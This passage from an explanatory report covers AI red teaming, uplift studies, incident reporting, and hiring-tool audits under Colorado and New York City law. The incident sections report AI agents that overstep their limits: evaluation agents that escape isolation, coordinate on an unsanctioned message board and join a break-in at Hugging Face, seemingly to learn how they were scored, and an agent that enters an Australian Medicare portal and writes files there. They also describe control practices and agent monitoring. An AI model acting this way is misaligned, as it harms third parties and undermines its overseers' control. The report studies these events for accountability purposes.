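The ARIA pilot was also the qualifying round for a public red-teaming event. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, opened the online round in September and October 2024 to any US resident aged 18 or over. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled.

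The second round took place in person on 24–26 October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Four model owners submitted office software that used generative AI, including a tool that made videos from text. The organisers drew the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers online and divided them into two teams. The teams tried to produce failures in six risk categories from NIST's Generative AI Profile, then judged how useful the profile had been as a guide, which is rarely tested for voluntary frameworks.

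The full report never came out. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that about 40 participants found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Based on press reports, it attributes the decision not to publish to political pressure. Kennedy and colleagues described the event's design a year later but gave no failure rates and called the government partner "undisclosed".

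The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the teams made, how serious the failures were and how many had the same cause. A customer of one of the four model owners could not tell from it whether the owner's product was affected or whether anyone had fixed the problem. The exercise gave the public almost no evidence, even though it had outside testers, several products and official support, which is more than most red teaming has.

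### Measuring how far AI helps people do harm

A red team can show that a model gives a harmful answer, but the answer may be wrong, or freely available elsewhere. To learn whether it would help someone cause harm, researchers measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have access to AI:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Researchers usually measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's success at a harmful task, with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and give both groups the same task, normally a safer substitute for the harmful one. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22. That range includes both zero and a doubling of the success rate,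 so a trial with 200 volunteers could miss an effect that large.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on how to evaluate uplift, published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February. Common methods would help because developers use such evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Uplift results go out of date quickly. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which language models had not given beginners a clear advantage in laboratory work. The beginners may have lacked practical skills that text could not supply, but the transcripts showed that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the reassuring result was partly due to the poor quality of the 2025 models. Developers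 should repeat uplift studies for each major model and should not cite an old negative result as evidence that a new model is safe.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red teaming as a remedy for every risk "verges on security theater", reassuring people without making them much safer. They examined six red-teaming exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude, and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model.

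Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one released its full set of attacks, 38,961 in all. Developers often said little about their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems had been dealt with. Feffer and colleagues also argue that an internal team, because of its employer's interests, may never recommend stopping a release, while an external team that would recommend it usually has no power to stop it.

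Red-teaming research also lacked focus. Of the 104 papers in one survey, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. A claim that a model was red-teamed could therefore refer to tests for very different risks.

The best reply comes from Feffer and colleagues themselves, who report that red teaming in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. That no developer withheld a model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the six cases came from public reports and news stories, which are unlikely to mention a model that a company quietly abandoned. Red teaming also succeeds when it finds a fault early enough for the developer to fix it before release.

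Developers have a fair reason to keep some details private, since a full report could help attackers. But this does not justify withholding information that would not help anyone defeat a safeguard, such as the version tested, the testers' hours and access, the number of attempts, the failures by severity, the share fixed and the risks not tested. Feffer and colleagues specifically ask developers to disclose costs and untested risks.

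The lack of standards is slowly becoming less of a problem. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in draft in August, gives a method for building evaluations around an organisation's own aims. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, including agents, and for the defences against them. If two red teams use the same terms, a buyer can at least see whether they tested for the same thing.

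Red teaming is a useful way to find faults, but critics are right to call it theatre when it is treated as proof of safety. In the six cases, no one had set a consequence in advance, such as a rule that a single disclosure of another applicant's file would stop the launch.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Many useful testers work for neither the developer nor the government. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what red teamers do. NIST's center has negotiated a waiver from frontier laboratories, but a university researcher or journalist who does the same testing without one risks a closed account or a lawsuit.

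In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask major developers to make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Trusted bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

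A malicious user could claim to be a researcher, so the protection can depend on whether the person reported the flaw promptly, avoided harming others and left private data alone. Someone who used a flaw to steal data would lose the protection whatever their profession. Good faith will still be hard to judge when a researcher publishes a flaw before the company has fixed it, especially if the company has ignored the report for months.

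A company can withdraw a voluntary promise not to sue testers, and the promise does not bind prosecutors or other firms whose systems the test touches. A statute could offer firmer protection. Testers also need more than protection from lawsuits. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the US policy institute IAPS, recommends that outside testers have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. An unfunded researcher with an ordinary user account, for example, has independence but may lack the other three.

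The regional authority can, without waiting for a statute, require the vendor to let a university team or a trade union test the ranking tool without legal risk, and to answer each serious finding in writing within 30 days. Requiring answers matters as much as allowing the tests, because a safe harbour protects the person who reports a fault but does not oblige the company to do anything about it.

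## Incident reporting, human review and appeal

Some faults appear only after launch, when a vendor changes the model or people use a system in ways no tester tried. Staff or outsiders may then report an incident, or an applicant may appeal a decision that went against them. Unlike a successful appeal, which helps one applicant, a good incident report can protect everyone who applies afterwards.

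### The path of an incident report

Suppose the regional authority has put its ranking tool into use. After an update by the vendor in March, the share of applicants with career breaks who reach the top quarter falls from 18% to 6%. Handling the incident well would take six steps:

1. Somebody detects the fault. A recruiter might notice it in the monthly sample of low-ranked applications. Rejected applicants are unlikely to, because each sees only one result.
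2. Staff save the evidence, including the version number, the applications and the scores.
3. The authority stops the ranking or returns to February's version.
4. It tells the applicants affected, ideally while the jobs are still open.
5. It tells the vendor and the regulator, since other employers may have installed the same update.
6. It publishes what happened, so that buyers of similar tools can check their own.

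Shutting down a faulty AI system quickly may erase the records that would explain the fault, but shutting it down slowly lets the harm continue. Japan's AI Safety Institute adds that ordinary incident-response frameworks are inadequate when nobody can observe why a system made a decision. An organisation that cannot tell how far the damage extends may suspend much more than it needs to. The institute therefore proposes evaluating AI systems on observability (whether staff can see what a system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it).

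### The ten practices of October 2026

US guidance on AI incidents is recent. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants. The workshop examined both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report, IR 8621. Areas for future work include evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

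Before NIST published IR 8621 in November, it had issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
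| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Under the first practice, a developer gives each agent only the access its task requires, limits communication between agents, and builds a way to cut agents off quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. The second practice includes drills, severity scores and a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

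Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents. Earlier that month, Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, had told Congress that leading developers did almost exactly this because their tests produce so much data. Executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

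The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one. Including near-misses is sensible because a developer can learn from a failed escape with little harm done.

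This definition leaves out most of the faults that matter to job applicants. A ranking tool that marks people down for career breaks is doing the task its operator gave it, so the fault is not a control incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses a broader category in its slides on AI incidents, which includes discrimination, user error and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives).

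### The EU's duty to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

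| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the regulator. Providers also need a reporting procedure in their quality management systems, and regulators can fine those that lack one.

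The ranking tool's fault could well count as a serious incident if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. For Annex III systems, though, the reporting duty will matter mainly from 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules begin to apply. The reporting deadline also doesn't start to run while a fault goes unnoticed, so a provider that monitors its product badly may have less to report than a careful one.

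### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next month, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

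This was one of the better examples of voluntary reporting, because the public got an outside account within weeks. But critics quoted by Johnson object that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR, to examine such incidents, and ask why the companies do not use established incident-response firms. METR's detailed findings are a good answer to doubts about its competence, but they do not resolve who should choose the investigator. In a voluntary system, the company under investigation normally does.

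The break-in also led OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation activity, and it found that an agent had entered Australian government systems in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles the dates from press reports and OpenAI's account. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
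|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
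| 24 September | The prime minister criticises OpenAI publicly | 98 |

The agent had been researching public healthcare costs, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI reported that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

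Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about 58 days of the 84-day delay, then knew for about 26 days before telling Australia. A 15-day limit from the day of discovery would have brought the email forward only to the end of August. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay much more.

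OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU's two-stage report is designed for this situation. A short first notice would have let Services Australia check its own logs while OpenAI kept investigating.

Australian officials were also slow. They alerted the cybersecurity agency four days after reading the email, and another week passed before anyone asked OpenAI for details. A company that sends serious news to a general inbox shares the blame for such delays, but a reporting duty would also need a government contact point whose staff recognise urgent messages.

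Neither the October practices nor Article 73 would have forced OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The practices are voluntary, and Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, not an agent in a developer's tests that enters a website in Australia. Ordinary cybersecurity law may not require such reports either. The US passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents, but its details were still uncertain in September 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). Under that law the victim must report, but the victim may not know that anything has happened. In the Medicare case, the developer found the breach and the victim learned of it by email.

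Other cases probably remain undiscovered. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed escapes from test environments that summer, and Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies thought hundreds or even thousands more were possible. The number of published incidents therefore depends partly on how hard each company has looked for them.

### Notice, reasons and correction in Colorado

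People who lose a job or a loan because of an automated decision need their own remedy. The AI RMF leaves the appeal process to the organisation, while US federal agencies have a separate duty to offer appeals. Colorado's new statute gives individuals rights against companies from 1 January 2027, though it drops the impact assessments its predecessor required.

According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, a deployer must give clear notice before using a covered system that technology will help make the decision. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role, and to tell the person how to find out more. An offer on much worse terms can count as an adverse outcome, even without a refusal.

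The person may then see the personal data behind the decision, correct inaccurate data, and ask for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision, and training for the task
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- know the system's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output
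- avoid simply deferring to that output

For a Colorado employer with the ranking tool, the primary evidence would include the application itself. Somebody would finally have to read it.

The right to correct data would do little for applicants with career breaks, because their CVs are accurate and the fault is in how the tool scores them. The statute does not require a deployer to correct scores, predictions or opinions, so these applicants depend on human review. If all 15,000 applicants whose CVs went unread asked for it, the reading would take 1,000 hours, and the employer might argue that so much work was not commercially reasonable.

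Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so an applicant cannot sue under it. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to cure a violation that the attorney general considers curable. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, which the attorney general can use as evidence. Some sectors are largely exempt, including many health care organisations and insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms.

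### The dispute over the draft rules

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects most strongly to the draft's presumption that a system "materially influenced" a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its staff independently reviewed substantial information.

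Crenshaw replies that agreement does not prove influence. A recruiter who would have rejected an applicant anyway is presumed to have followed the tool, and a more accurate tool will agree with good recruiters more often. This is true, but only the employer can show what its recruiter read and when. The presumption also brings a duty to explain and reconsider rather than a finding of wrongdoing, so a mistaken presumption does fairly little harm.

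The draft also accepts "consistently applied hard cut-offs" as grounds for rebuttal. That makes sense for a human rule, such as requiring a nursing licence. But if it also covered a cut-off in the tool's own ranking, an employer could avoid the duties for applications that nobody reads. The final rules should make clear that it does not cover such cut-offs.

The Chamber's other objections concern cost and secrecy:

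| Draft rule | Chamber's objection | Chamber's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Name each source of personal data | Tracing every source may be impossible for large deployers | Disclose categories of sources |
| Give people their final score or rank on request | It could expose how a proprietary model works | Disclose the kinds of data behind the score |
| Within 15 days, list third parties that hold relevant data outside the deployer's control | Too little time to trace every supplier | Name only the direct supplier, within 45 days |
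| Comply from 1 January 2027 | Final rules will arrive only shortly before | Allow at least 12 months after publication |

The complaint about timing is the strongest, because companies cannot train reviewers to a standard that is not yet final. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise does not bind later decisions. The proposal on sources is weaker, because someone whose file contains another person's criminal record needs to know which database to correct and could not learn that from the phrase "public records".

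Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. They welcomed the draft as a step forward but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, made the same criticism at the public hearing on 26 October.

### Whether human reviewers correct the errors

Laboratory evidence gives little reason to trust human reviewers who see an AI's recommendation first. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

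Experience only partly protects human reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

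*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, which probably helped. The finding supports Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence.

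Letting people override an algorithm can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An organisation should therefore check the results of its reviewers' decisions as well as those of its software.

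None of these studies tested reviews that people requested after being refused. A reviewer handling such a request has a specific complaint to investigate and may examine the case more closely, but may also hesitate to reverse a colleague. An employer could reduce the score's influence by hiding it until the reviewer has made a provisional decision.

Even excellent reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them. Suppose 2% of the 15,000 applicants whose applications were not read ask for review. The 300 reviews would take 20 hours, and about 47 would concern people with career breaks. Over a full year, the fall from 18% to 6% in the share of applicants with career breaks who rank in the top quarter would push out 300 of the 2,500 people in that group. At the same rate of appeal, only about six of the 300 people pushed out would ask for review. That is too few to reveal a pattern, so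 the employer would still need to read a random sample of the applications that nobody had appealed.

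## Independent audit and certification

Appeals bring up only the faults that applicants notice, so somebody also has to check how a system treats everyone. An audit does this by examining a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and it is independent if the examiner has no stake in the result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that laws calling for AI audits often leave vague what an audit is. The word covers at least three arrangements:

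| | Internal audit | Audit that the firm pays for | Audit by a body with its own powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Management | A law, a standard or the contract, with the auditor filling gaps | A statute, or the body itself |
| Who gets access | Employees, as far as management allows | The auditor, as far as the firm and its suppliers agree | The body's staff, who can demand records |
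| Who sees the result | Executives and perhaps the board | The firm, and sometimes the public | The body, and often a legislature, a court or the public |

The regional authority's own audit office could read every application and interview every recruiter, but the authority's chief executive could shelve the report. An outside firm can be more critical, though it will probably want its contract renewed. A public body with legal powers does not need the authority's permission or future business, but it may lack staff who understand the system.

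### New York City's bias audits

The best-studied audit requirement for AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has applied since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit. In one of the city's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor supplies the data.

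An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor obtains records of the tool's past use, from this employer or from several that use the same tool. Artificial test data is acceptable only when there are too few real records.
2. The auditor groups the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
3. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants who move forward.
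4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio.
5. The auditor counts the applicants whose sex or race is unknown, because the calculation leaves them out.

The employer then posts a summary on its website with the rates, the ratios and the source of the data. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

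The formula is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 30% of one group and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate move forward, the ratio is 0.6. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool under that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

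Suppose the regional authority were a New York employer. In its trial on 20,000 old applications, half the applicants were women, as were 2,000 of the 2,500 applicants with career breaks. Men and women with career breaks did equally badly.

| Fictional trial | Applicants | In the top quarter | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 | 2,560 | 25.6% | 1.00 |
| Women | 10,000 | 2,440 | 24.4% | 0.95 |
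| No career break | 17,500 | 4,550 | 26% | 1.00 |
| Career break | 2,500 | 450 | 18% | 0.69 |

Local Law 144 requires the first two rows but not the last two, so the authority would publish a reassuring 0.95 and the fault would stay hidden. Even after the vendor's faulty update in March, when only 6% of people with career breaks reached the top quarter, the ratio for women would be about 0.88.

### What the ratio misses

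The required groups leave out age, disability, pregnancy and career breaks. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this narrow focus partly to industry lobbying.

The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that ranked people at random would score close to 1 for every large group.

For tools that give scores, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The ranking tool gives scores, but recruiters who use it read only the top quarter of applicants. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women scored above the median, the official ratio would be 1. The top quarter could still contain 3,000 men and 2,000 women, so the ratio at the recruiters' cutoff would be 0.67.

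Small groups produce unstable ratios. In one of the city's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, for a ratio of 0.79. One more success would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. Leaving them out would be statistically reasonable, but it would remove the only ratio below 0.8 in that example. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate.

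Missing data can matter more than any of this. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women move forward, and another 20 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such a figure could be off by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group:

- lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) = 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5%, a ratio of 0.75
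- highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown) = 65 ÷ 120 = 54.2%, a ratio of 1.08

They found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where an audit gave the number of these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. They acknowledge that the calculation rests on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

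### How employers responded

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether an ordinary job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
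| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Most employers in the sample recruit university graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that an employer sends only to applicants.

The study cannot show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides whether its own practice meets one of these conditions. Two companies that use identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' work.

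The law covers the ranking tool because the score is the only factor for the 15,000 applications that nobody reads. But an employer could point out that recruiters may open any application they like, describe the score as one consideration among several, and post nothing. Someone looking at the employer's website could not distinguish it from an employer that has never heard of the law or one that uses no such tool.

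Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation because outsiders cannot tell whether the law required one. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but neither they nor the city can calculate a rate of violation.

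New York could require any employer that uses hiring software to put on record a short statement of why the law does or does not cover the tool, which the city could then check. The EU requires providers that claim an exemption to record their reasons in a similar way.

### Which results reach the public

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

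The published results fit that account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas auditors in the companion study thought that many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, where 9 of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low, because each report in that study had about 30 ratios. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one. Some employers therefore publish unfavourable figures, but nobody knows how many others withhold theirs.

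The published audits were often poor evidence about the employers that posted them. An employer could rely on an audit of pooled data that came mostly from other companies' applicants, and the reports usually did not show the proportions. About 16% of reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure the tool at all. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record of earlier results.

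Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository run by the enforcement agency, permanent copies of old audits, a standard format and a wider set of protected groups. The repository would cost little and solve several problems, but it would lack any audits that employers did not submit.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' posted audits, in which the department had found only one. They also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring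 tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

Both reviews started from audits that companies had posted, so even the stricter one could not identify companies that had posted nothing. Complaints are unlikely to identify those companies either, because applicants who don't know that software ranked their applications won't know to complain about it.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would improve on reading summaries because an inspector could see how far down the ranking the recruiters read. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the department also has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic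 decisions an early priority. The City Council, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification is a formal statement by an accredited body that an organisation or product meets a standard. Dhiman reports that a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

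Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The first audit has two stages. Auditors check whether the organisation's documents and plans are ready, then return to see whether staff follow them. They work from samples because they cannot read every record. At the regional authority, they might interview the head of recruitment, pick a few systems from the inventory, and ask for each one's risk assessment, test results and signed decision to deploy.

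Suppose the authority has 40 AI systems, two of which lack a proper impact assessment, and the auditors pick five at random. They have about a 76% chance of missing both, or (35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39). Good auditors would improve their chances of finding them by choosing the riskiest systems first, but they can choose only from those in the inventory.

Auditors do not test even the systems they sample. If they picked the ranking tool, they would find records of a trial, a failed threshold and a manager's written reasons for going ahead anyway. These records could satisfy the standard because they show the management system operating, even though the tool would still mark people down for career breaks.

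The organisation also defines the scope of its management system, which may cover only one division or product line. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope and the Statement of Applicability as well as the certificate. The detailed audit report normally goes to the organisation, not the public.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and mainly aims to ensure that auditors know enough about AI to assess the systems they audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars a certifier from consulting on the management systems it certifies, and it requires someone outside the audit team to make the final decision. An accreditation body checks that the certifier follows these rules, but the organisation being certified still chooses and pays the certifier.

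### California's independent verification organisations

California's Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors by creating a state designation for "independent verification organizations". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

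A person, company, university or nonprofit that audits AI can apply to become a verifier. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the party it assesses.

The statute contains no safety standard to audit AI systems against. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers existing standards when it writes its criteria for auditors. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts will advise the agency. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version under which a new commission would have written both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The final text has no such commission, but it refers to standards "identified" under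 the law, so the agency may adopt some existing ones.

Developers and deployers do not have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, and the state does not endorse any system.

Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but it need not report its audit findings. Developers are accountable only to the verifier they choose to hire, so a developer could keep an unfavorable audit private, as some New York employers apparently did.

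A companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, goes further by requiring anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls needed to comply with state law to join a public register from 1 January 2029. The public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove offenders from the register and refer their cases to the attorney general. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a client during the audit. Drafts of the bill would have extended this ban for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted version does not, so job talks could begin soon after the auditor signs the report.

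### The auditor's conflict of interest

SB 813 lets a verifier charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the verifier still has a financial reason to avoid losing clients. A verifier with five clients paying equal fees loses a fifth of its income if one leaves after a critical report. That risk can affect how the verifier words a borderline finding, even if nobody mentions it.

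Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its tests. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect, although it had passed some tools despite lacking demographic data for most applicants. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have published only good results, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

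Paying auditors from a common pool is the most direct remedy. Companies would pay a levy, and a public body would assign each of them an auditor. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported emissions more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories as usual, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the pool alone achieved. Rechecking may have mattered a great deal, and it is harder for AI audits, which depend more on judgement than pollution readings do.

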